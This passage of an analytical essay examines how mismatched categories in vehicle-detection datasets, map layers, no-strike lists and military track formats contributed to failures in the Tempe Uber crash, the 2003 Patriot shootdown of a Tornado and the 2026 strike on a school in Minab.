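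| xView | A kind of truck | No class of its own | No class of its own |
| EAGLE | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | Not listed under either class |
| FAIR1M | Its own class | No class of its own | No class of its own |
| VisDrone | No class of its own | No class of its own | Its own class, "motor" |
| nuScenes detection challenge | Its own class | Void | Its own class |
| Mixed Signals | Its own class | Emergency vehicle | Its own class |

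Standards bodies also differ on whether a trailer is a vehicle. The European body ETSI classes it as one in *s4auto:Trailer*, an entry in its vocabulary for the car industry, and defines it as a "non-self propelled vehicle". In ASAM's *Review feedback* on a draft standard for driving simulations, a reviewer notes that trailers are on the list of vehicle categories and asks why a trailer is a vehicle at all.

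Under the Mixed Signals instructions, annotators include a truck's cargo in the truck's box unless the cargo is itself a vehicle. A stack of timber therefore counts as part of the truck, but a car does not. Annotators could treat a boat either way, because the instructions do not specify whether a boat is a vehicle.

Label sets often have no class for wrecked vehicles. xView has a class for damaged buildings but none for damaged vehicles, so an annotator who sees a burnt-out truck has to label it a truck or leave it unlabelled. Mixed Signals records whether an object is moving or static, and "static" covers parked vehicles, waiting vehicles and, presumably, wrecks. The commander in the earlier example could not use either set of labels to find out how many vehicles the enemy could move tonight.

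FAIR1M has a separate class for farm tractors, while xView puts them in the same class as scrapers, under the parent category "engineering vehicle", which also includes tower cranes. VisDrone's organisers ignored tankers and forklift trucks when they scored detectors because these vehicles are rare. A high VisDrone score is therefore no evidence that a drone can find fuel tankers, which might be the vehicles an officer cares about most.

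*Joint-SRVDNet* (2020) may have the strangest "vehicle" class. The paper deletes nine of DOTA's 15 categories and merges the other six, which it lists as small vehicles, large vehicles, planes, helicopters, ships and storage tanks.

Most of these decisions make sense for the purpose at hand. The German Aerospace Center's *XWHEEL dataset for vehicle detection in the Global South from aerial imagery* classifies traffic in Dar es Salaam by number of wheels, size and motor in order to estimate emissions. It proposes merging bicycles with motorcycles because bicycles were rare and even the annotators were often unsure which was which. Merging them adds little error to an emissions estimate if there are few bicycles, but the error might be large if a system using the merged class were ordered to stop motorcycles at a bridge.

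Such differences make it harder for engineers to combine datasets. In *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues compared three sets of street images and found that the single class "vehicle" in Waymo's data covers five classes in one of the others and nine in the third. Sometimes two classes overlap without either containing the other. A "police vehicle" in nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, may be either a "car" or a "motorcycle" in Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) uses the term "label shift" for different objects under similar labels. In its example, bike lanes belong to the road in one dataset and to the sidewalk in another, so two groups of engineers could look at the same picture and label it differently.

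A correct total can hide a category mismatch, as it did with the buildings in the village. Suppose a yard contains four cars, three motorcycles, two parked trailers and a tower crane. A commander asks how many vehicles could drive away tonight, and the right answer is seven, counting the cars and the motorcycles. Software that follows xView's classes and counts everything under its passenger, truck and engineering headings also reports seven, but it counts the cars, the trailers and the crane. Only the four cars are in both counts, so precision and recall are both 4/7, or 57%.

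### Forced choice and the answer "unknown"

A classifier with a fixed list has to share out its confidence among the classes on that list. The usual method gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 2 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for bus give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the object were a haystack and all three scores fell by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, the software would still report a car with 67% confidence, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

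Many detectors are a little less constrained because they have a "background" option or score each class separately, so they can leave an object without a box. An unlisted object then gets either a wrong label or no label, and no label can be the worse result when the order is to keep away from certain things.

Open-set methods add another possible answer, "unknown". OpenMax, an early method that Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, measures how far the network's internal response to an object is from its typical response to each class, and moves probability to "unknown" as the distance grows. The response to the haystack would probably be far from the typical responses to cars, trucks and buses, so the software could flag it for a person to look at.

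"Unknown" is for objects unlike anything in training. A catch-all class such as FAIR1M's "other-vehicle" is different, because annotators applied that label to real examples and a network learns it like any other class.

Open-set methods help software handle objects that nobody thought to list, but many category mismatches involve objects that closely resemble its training data. If that data labels trailers as trucks, the software will treat a trailer as a normal truck. A lorry that the army requisitioned this morning may have a new legal status, but it looks like every other lorry. The software therefore has no basis for labelling either object "unknown".

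### Detectors that accept any phrase

Newer detectors don't need a fixed list of classes. The user types a phrase, and the software converts both the phrase and regions of the image into lists of numbers, then draws boxes around the regions whose numbers best match those of the phrase. It has learned to make these matches from large collections of captioned or labeled images. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, can also accept a paragraph of explanation. With either kind of software, commanders could apparently enter their own words directly.

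In 2025 tests, text-prompted detection worked much better for common objects than for unusual ones. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) gathered 100 datasets with 564 classes that rarely appear in internet images. GroundingDINO, a text-prompted detector, scored 49.2 out of 100 in mean average precision on an older benchmark of common objects and 16 on the new one. The new benchmark includes 11,627 aerial images with 29 classes, but it also includes X-rays, documents and factory parts, so the score of 16 does not measure performance on drone footage alone.

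They also tested whether explanations help by giving two general models the kind of instructions human annotators receive, with example pictures. Qwen2.5-VL improved, but Gemini 2.5 Pro became considerably worse. Newer versions of both models may well follow definitions better. Perhaps more tellingly, when the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to draft the instructions from class names and sample images, it often wrote the descriptions from the names without using the images.

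Some published scores also come from an easier task than a commander would set. Robicheaux and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL's developers prompted it only with classes present in each image, which greatly reduces false detections. Someone who sends a drone to find out whether there are launchers in a valley cannot limit the prompts this way, because they don't yet know whether any launchers are there.

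*Beyond General Prompts* (2025) shows that the wording of a prompt also matters: "goggles" leads a detector to box objects the user did not want. The paper proposes automatically scoring candidate prompts and keeping those that fit the target class and are distinct from similar classes. This requires someone to name the similar classes beforehand, but in a category mismatch nobody has noticed that there is a similar class to name.

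A detector with an open vocabulary can still take its word meanings from an existing class list. *RT-OVAD* (2024) tests a text-prompted detector for aerial images on xView by training it on 48 of the 60 classes and treating the other 12, such as "pickup truck" and "excavator", as new. But xView's annotators had already decided what those 12 names cover. One of the 48 training phrases is "passenger car", which means a railway carriage in xView's hierarchy, so an operator who typed it to find family cars might get railway carriages instead.

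Comparing the labels as text would not reveal this mismatch. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) estimates how much detectors' performance drops between datasets because their label lists differ. One of its evaluations matches each predicted label to the most textually similar label in the other dataset, if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This sensibly accepts "automobile" from a detector where the annotators wrote "car". But it would also match "car" with xView's "passenger car", which means a railway carriage.

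People also disagree about what fits a phrase, and Meta's benchmark for SAM 3 makes some allowance for this. SAM 3 is a model that outlines everything in an image that fits a short phrase. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that three annotators worked from scratch on each pair of phrase and image, without seeing the model's output. When a phrase was vague, they sometimes disagreed about whether the thing was in the image at all. The researchers conclude that a model's answer can differ from an annotator's without being wrong.

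Agreement between people is reported as the median score from a thousand runs. In each run, two of the three annotators are picked at random for each pair, and the score is how well their answers match across the benchmark. A second, more lenient protocol, called "oracle", compares an answer with all the available ones and counts the best match.

Suppose the phrase is "vehicle" and the image shows ten cars, two trailers and a wreck. One annotator marks only the cars, another adds the trailers, and the third marks all 13 objects. A model that marks all 13 gets full credit under the oracle protocol, because its answer matches the third annotator's. That scoring is fair when the phrase has several reasonable readings, but a commander is in effect one particular annotator. If this commander meant only the cars, the same answer has a precision of 10/13, or 77%.

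A detector can therefore accept a word without applying it as the commander means it. A text-prompted detector would accept "civilian object" or "hostile vehicle" and might return plausible boxes, presumably around things that resemble pictures with similar captions. Nothing in that process checks who has declared which force hostile. With a fixed list, an engineer who looks for "hostile" finds no such class and has to link the word to something else, which gives someone a chance to notice the substitution. A free-text box removes that step. The strongest argument for text-prompted models is that they can accept a definition along with the word, such as "count a trailer only if it is attached to a truck", which a fixed-class detector cannot do without new labels or extra code. How much this helps depends on whether the commander thinks, before the flight, to say how trailers should be counted.

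### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

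The car's sensors picked up the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. The NTSB concluded in its report that the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

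The clearest category mismatch was in the software's design, which, according to the NTSB, "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Drivers expect that some people will cross in the wrong place. The software made no provision for them, and wouldn't have even if every sensor and classifier had worked to specification.

The changes of class look more like recognition errors, because she was neither a vehicle nor an unknown kind of object. The label "bicycle" is harder to judge. Kennerlev and colleagues found that some driving datasets label a cyclist and the bicycle as one object and others label them separately, and a person pushing a bicycle on foot fits neither convention neatly. A separate design decision, to discard her earlier positions, made every change of label more dangerous. The label "unknown" did not help either, because the software predicted only that an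 unknown object would stay where it was.

Other causes of the crash had nothing to do with classes. The safety driver was watching a video, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports. The NTSB also lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers, the pedestrian's impairment, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. An attentive driver might have prevented the crash even with the old software.

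### The Patriot and the Tornado

The software's categories were too narrow in the Tempe crash, but a category that is too wide can also contribute to deaths. This happened in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, when a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

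The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the Patriot's own. It did so from the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a radio query with a code. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base.

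These criteria were the battery's target profile. The crew meant to shoot at Iraqi anti-radiation missiles (H), but the computer applied that label to anything that moved in certain ways and gave no valid reply (M). The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. A profile that covers missiles from all over the world also has poor precision where few such missiles are present and many friendly aircraft are descending to land.

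Equipment problems, as well as the mismatch, contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The battery could not query the second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes for it. If all the equipment had worked, the Tornado would have been outside M and its crew would have lived. But the criteria would have been just as broad, and the next aircraft whose IFF failed to reply would have faced the same danger.

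The board named several other factors. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The planners who set the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

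The battery's crew followed their rules of engagement. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, but the symbol did not show how many other things could have produced it. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

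## What map layers record about buildings, and what they leave out

The Patriot's computer could have changed its label for the Tornado within seconds because it kept receiving new radar data. A map layer doesn't receive new data continuously, so a building labeled as barracks keeps that label until someone changes it, even if the troops have left and children have moved in. Planning software treats a ten-year-old label the same as a new one unless its designers gave it a rule about the age of labels.

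### From a roof to a record

Most buildings are now mapped from patches of pixels in aerial and satellite images. Microsoft's Global ML Building Footprints, a free dataset of more than a billion outlines, was made this way. A neural network marks the pixels that seem to belong to buildings, and a second program turns each patch into a polygon with straight edges. Each entry holds the coordinates of the polygon's corners and, in some places, an estimated height or a confidence score, but it has no field for what the building is used for.

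Microsoft's documentation gives a precision of 95.7% and recall of 85.4% in the Middle East, against 94.4% and 70.9% in Africa. In a Middle Eastern district with 1,000 buildings, a network working at those rates would miss 146 buildings and draw about 38 outlines around things that are not buildings. In an African district of the same size, it would miss 291. These are regional averages, so accuracy in a particular village could be much higher or lower, and they measure only whether a building stands where the outline is. Microsoft also warns that Bing Maps, the source of the images, combines pictures from many providers, which makes any single outline difficult to date.

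Map producers then classify the polygon using a feature catalogue, a fixed list of feature types and their properties that serves as the map's ontology. In the Feature and Attribute Coding Catalogue, which many military digital maps follow, the code AL015 means "building". The building's function goes in a separate field, which the producer can leave blank.

The European Union's INSPIRE specification for buildings, a civil standard for exchanging map data, is more explicit about what a producer might not know. It limits buildings to permanent structures, so the hospital tents in the village described earlier would probably not qualify. The roofless barracks would, because the field for a building's condition allows the value "ruin". Another field records current use from a list of broad categories (a school and a hospital would both come under public services), but a producer can divide a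 building between uses by percentage.

A producer can also leave the use field void and give a reason. "Unknown" means the producer does not know this building's use, while "unpopulated" means the producer's dataset does not record use at all. Software that reads both as blank loses a useful distinction, since a request to check one building might resolve an "unknown" value but not an "unpopulated" one.

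The dates in INSPIRE are easy to misread because they record when the current version of an entry joined the dataset. If a technician corrects a building's height in 2026, the entry gets a 2026 date, even if nobody has checked the building's use since 2013. A planner who sorts entries by date would see this one among the most recent.

When a school takes over a barracks, the building's outline and feature code remain correct, but its recorded function is now wrong. Playground markings or a new gate can reveal the change, though somebody has to look for them and then correct the entry.

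### What an empty place on the map means

A void field belongs to a building that is already on the map, so it has a place for a reason. Where a layer has no entry, there is nowhere to record one. The map looks the same whether surveyors visited the place and found no building or never went there.

If an aid agency maps schools in 12 of a district's 20 villages and finds nine, a planner who opens the resulting layer sees no schools in the other eight villages. If schools are equally common throughout the district, those eight villages have about six. Software that keeps drones away from listed schools would not keep them away from those six.

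The agency could prevent this by publishing a second layer that shows which area it surveyed and when. The software could then tell whether a spot has a school, had none when last surveyed, or was never surveyed. Someone would still have to decide what a drone should do over unsurveyed areas. Keeping out of all eight villages would protect the six schools but might make the mission impossible. If nobody decides, the drone will usually fly over the villages as if they had no schools, because route-planning software normally allows any route that no rule forbids.

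### No-strike lists and keep-out areas

Armed forces keep special layers for places they want to spare. In US practice, a no-strike list names objects that the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A restricted target list instead names valid military targets that come with conditions, such as a bridge that pilots may damage but not destroy because friendly troops will need it next week.

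Intelligence staff at the regional command maintain the no-strike list. They take entries from other government agencies and allies, and aid organisations send them the coordinates of their clinics. An embassy that moves without telling anyone, or a village clinic whose staff do not know the list exists, will be listed correctly only if an analyst notices it.

To turn an entry into a keep-out area, planning software needs a shape and a distance. For a convex outline with area A and perimeter P, the zone within a distance r of the building has the area

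A + Pr + πr²

If a drone must stay 200 metres from a school measuring 60 by 40 metres, the keep-out zone covers about 0.168 square kilometres. If the list holds only a point at the school's centre, the software draws a circle of 0.126 square kilometres, a quarter less, and the drone could fly within about 164 metres of a corner without breaking the rule. The software then merges the zones for all the entries and plans a route outside them.

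A no-strike list and a target list may draw on the same record of a building's function. If that record is outdated, it can put the building on the target list and also keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would reveal no conflict.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. People approved the strike using decision-support software, so it was not the act of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and most of the public account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

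The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry. They describe two missiles hitting the two-storey building and its grounds. An earlier legal analysis, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, counted three. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a father who had come to collect his two sons said a teacher was telephoning other parents when the first explosion came.

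The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Washington Post dates the wall between them to 2015. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to Yuan (2026), who summarised a CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

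The evidence went beyond satellite pictures. Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the school's own website, and Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

Accounts differ on what American records called the building. One person told The Washington Post that it had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot listed as a target in the same area. Just Security, drawing on The New York Times, describes a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) code that marked the building as part of the military installation. According to a news report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used outdated DIA data to create the strike coordinates. In all of these accounts, the missiles hit the location the officers had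 targeted.

### The 2019 note and the age warnings

At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database that the armed forces use to develop targets, so the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times in later years, but none updated the official record.

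That record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Each potential target has a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under it current. The Washington Post's source thought that in this case the responsibility fell to either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA.

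The databases contained warnings about old records. According to Aydogan (2026) and Straight Arrow News, CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders set the warnings aside for speed. Analysts were updating records before the war but ran out of time. They started with mobile and high-threat targets and left fixed sites like the one in Minab for later.

This order has an obvious logic, since a missile launcher may have driven away by the afternoon while a building stays put. But a fixed location is no guarantee of a fixed use. If 1% of fixed sites changed use each year, and none changed back, then after ten years the share with a new use would be

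1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

In a list of 1,000 such sites, about 96 would carry the wrong label. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real rate might be far lower. A warning based on age would appear on all 1,000 records without showing which 96 were wrong, so a commander in a hurry might come to see it as clutter. Somebody would have to look at every site again to find the 96.

The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process.

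The warnings may also matter legally. According to Just Security, commanders were unlikely to face war-crimes liability without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. An alert that a record is old is a weaker warning, because it does not mention a school. The Los Angeles Times reported, however, that United Nations investigators later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

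### What staff expected of Maven

Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that it ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work took minutes with Maven.

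Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often form working assumptions that differ from the contract.

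The staff and the company seem to have understood a site's appearance in Maven differently. Some users presumably assumed that a listed target's data had passed a check for age and consistency. According to Palantir, the software did not guarantee this. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

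Reporters have disagreed about how much AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who missed the changes in the imagery or failed to enter the school in the database. Officials who later described the inquiry listed overreliance on AI among several causes. These accounts are fairly consistent, because people had mislabelled the building years before Maven handled it, and some of the people who might have caught the mistake in February trusted the software to do it. Overreliance refers to the staff's behaviour, and nothing in the published reporting shows that Maven changed a correct label into a wrong one.

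Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm did not review the Minab target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and according to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the building.

### The dead, and the unpublished inquiry

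The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). That figure comprises 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times put the total at nearly 200 in an earlier article, but at more than 150, including at least 123 children, in its account of the inquiry. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, and Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students. The itemised counts are probably more reliable, but no independent body has settled the number.

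An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings to the command in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment were finished within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. One US official said the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, but another of Cohen's sources disagreed and said both could have been done at the same time.

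In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft provisions in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not given a cause for the strike. The public therefore cannot see the target record, the wording of the age warnings, the name of the person who approved the target, or what Maven displayed to them.

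### Whether Minab was a category mismatch

By "Revolutionary Guard facility", the commanders presumably meant a place that the Guard was using for military purposes in February 2026 (H). The database applied the label to places that analysts had filed under it and not since removed (M). The school was in M but not in H. As far as the reporting shows, the database returned the stored label as its designers intended, so this is a category mismatch of the kind caused by a stale date.

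This was partly a problem of bad data. Analysts were responsible for keeping the record current and had the pictures, but they did not change the entry. If "the system" includes those analysts, it was not working as built, and the word "mismatch" adds little. Wherever one draws the system's boundary, the fix did not require a new ontology. Albergotti's experts said the building would have come off the target list if somebody had identified it as a school, so the targeting process already had a use for that category.

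An updated record could still have misled someone if it described the building's ownership instead of its use. The Washington Post notes that the school may have remained affiliated with the Guard's navy. "Revolutionary Guard property" might have been a true description of a building full of children, though its legal status depended on how people were using it. Analysts cannot tell the school from the base using a layer that stores only the owner, however often they update it.

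The Minab case shows that a wrong label can survive several human reviews and an age warning. An autonomous system that took its targets or keep-out areas from the same database would start with the same label, and its designers would have to build in any checks. The case offers no evidence about how well a machine can interpret a commander's words, or about detectors that confuse one object with another, because nobody gave a drone a plain-language order and the missile didn't have to recognize a school by camera.

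### Belgrade and Kunduz

Two earlier American strikes on protected buildings also involved maps or lists, but they went wrong at different points.

| Strike | Intended target | Main error | Protected building's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency | Wrong location | Listed at its old address |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Afghan intelligence building held by the Taliban | Wrong building, and a list that did not reach the crew | Correct |
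| Minab, 2026 | Revolutionary Guard naval site | Right location, wrong use | Not public |

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a committee of the House of Representatives that July that the agency had the correct street address of the intended target, a Yugoslav procurement headquarters, but no coordinates. An officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a technique that suits a soldier navigating on foot but is too imprecise for bombing. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

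Checks against lists of protected sites should have caught this mistake, but the embassy had moved across the city a few years earlier and the databases still had its old address. A keep-out area drawn from that entry would have protected a building the diplomats had left. Just Security cites the case as an example of reliance on an outdated map. That description fits the failed check better than the original mistake, because a perfect map of embassies would have shown that the chosen spot was an embassy but would not have corrected the location of the procurement headquarters.

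On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, and killed 42 people by the charity's count. The hospital was on the no-strike list at the correct location. Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016 as a summary and a redacted report, found that the crew had taken off early in response to an urgent call, without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft's communications equipment then failed, which kept the crew from receiving information that might have made up for this.

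The coordinates the crew received for the Taliban-held building led the aircraft's sensors to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that fitted a verbal description of the target and settled on the hospital. Everyone involved would have agreed that a hospital was off limits. Shortly before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but they did not notice that the two positions matched.

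## How labels are translated between command systems

In Kunduz, people made mistakes in relaying and comparing information. Computers now do much of that work. A label from a drone's camera software may pass through a track record, a map symbol and a message to another unit before it returns to a drone as part of a task. Each format has its own permitted values. If a value has no counterpart in the next format, a developer has to pick the nearest value, leave the field blank or accept a default.

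Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck parked beside a farm, and the truck's label then travels through formats whose documentation is public.

### From the camera to a track record

For one video frame, the detector's neural network might output the corners of a box in pixels, the class "truck" and a score of 0.62. It may also have scored "van" and "trailer", but the software normally keeps only the class with the highest score.

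To put the truck on a shared map, a connecting program, called an integration, converts the box into a latitude and longitude and creates a track record. Lattice, software from the US defence company Anduril that combines sensor data and assigns tasks to drones, has one format for such records. Anduril's *Entities overview* describes a record as a set of components that developers can mix as needed. Every record must have an identifier, an expiry time, a flag showing whether it is live and the name of the integration that created it. A track also needs a location, a "milView" component that includes the side it is on (its "disposition"), and an "ontology" component, which holds a template name and two pieces of free text, one for the general type of thing and one for the exact model.

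The ontology component has no field for the detector's score of 0.62. Anduril's *Entity* describes a track quality value from 0 to 15, but this rates the track rather than the label "truck". Unless the developer stores the score elsewhere, a truck the detector barely recognised will look the same as one it scored at 0.99.

The camera does not show whose truck it is, so the developer must also decide which disposition the integration writes. If it writes none, the value will probably read as zero, the usual default for this kind of field, and Anduril uses zero for "unknown". For altitude, Anduril added a wrapper that distinguishes a missing value from a real zero, but its documentation shows no such wrapper for disposition. "Unknown" could therefore mean that an analyst studied the truck and could not identify it, or that nobody examined it.

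Lattice deletes a track when its expiry time passes, which in one of Anduril's sample records is five minutes after creation. If the drone flies off and nothing renews the record, the parked truck disappears from the map just as it would if it had driven away. Lattice also discards an update unless the integration changes the record's source time, so an ordinary bug could block a correction from "suspicious" to "neutral", and the operator would see only the old label.

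### Standard identities

The record appears on the map as a symbol. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), known as MIL-STD-2525D, set the rules for drawing these symbols and closely followed NATO's equivalent, APP-6. The department's *MIL-STD-2525E* (2022) has since replaced the 2014 standard. The shape and colour of each symbol's border, or frame, show a standard identity.

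| Identity | Meaning in the 2014 standard | Colour | Lattice disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has put the track through identification yet | Yellow | None |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow | Unknown |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan | Assumed friendly |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan | Friendly |
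| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green | Neutral |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile | Red | Suspicious |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat | Red | Hostile |

The standard treats "pending" as a valid condition but not as an identity. Lattice has no value for it, so a program that imports a pending track will most likely have to label it unknown. An officer who receives the track may then think someone has already tried to identify it.

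None of these identities means "civilian". Under the standard, a civilian truck can be a friend, neutral, unknown or hostile, and one of the sample symbols is for a hostile civilian car. If a designer had to link "civilian object" to one of these values and chose "neutral", which would be reasonable, a rule to keep away from neutral tracks would leave out any civilian truck still marked unknown. In an area with ten civilian trucks, of which analysts had identified only three, the rule would protect only those three. The display has no equivalent of the law's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, so a doubtful track stays yellow, the color for unknown.

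The colours can also hide that an operator had earlier identified something as civilian. Software may fill civilian symbols with purple, but suspect and hostile symbols must stay red. If someone marks a farmer's truck as suspect, its symbol turns from purple to red, and only the icon inside the frame can still show that the truck is civilian.

Lattice draws a specific icon only if the record's text exactly matches an entry on Anduril's list. The list has "vehicle", "car", "bicycle" and several military models, but no plain "truck", "trailer" or "generator". A record with the type "truck" therefore gets a generic icon for something on land, though anyone who opens the record can still see the word. A developer could write "car" instead to get a more specific icon, but that would make the record less accurate.

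### What "hostile" on a display permits

A red frame means that someone has assessed a track as a threat, but it does not authorise anyone to shoot. The standard's definition of "hostile" includes the caveat that the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage", and NATO's glossary uses the same wording. Whether a soldier may attack the track depends on the law and the rules of engagement, including whether it belongs to a declared hostile force or has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent.

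The standard's own examples include a symbol for a hostile medical unit, which would be an enemy field hospital or ambulance section. The frame is correct because the unit belongs to the enemy, but the law forbids attacking the unit unless it loses its protection. If a designer linked "hostile vehicles" in an order to every vehicle track with the disposition "hostile", the system's set would include enemy ambulances that the commander did not mean to include.

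People or programs can set the identity, and they may use very different rules. Anduril's *Auto Reconnaissance* is a sample program that looks for any non-friendly track within a certain distance of a drone or other asset, marks it suspicious and creates a task to investigate it. Under the military standard, a suspect is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality. The sample program could mark the parked truck suspicious because the drone flew towards it. The code is not from a fielded system, and an operator can override the identity it sets. But another officer would see the same frame on the symbol whether a program had measured a distance or an analyst had studied the video for an hour.

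### Cursor on Target

A neighbouring unit may use different software, so data about the truck has to be sent in a format that both sides can read. Cursor on Target is a message format that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began developing in 2002. Butler (2005), in *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target*, contrasts it with Link 16, an older military data network whose specification ran to 7,000 pages and which nobody had fully implemented in 20 years. The basic Cursor on Target message has 12 required attributes, and a good developer could get it working in about 12 hours.

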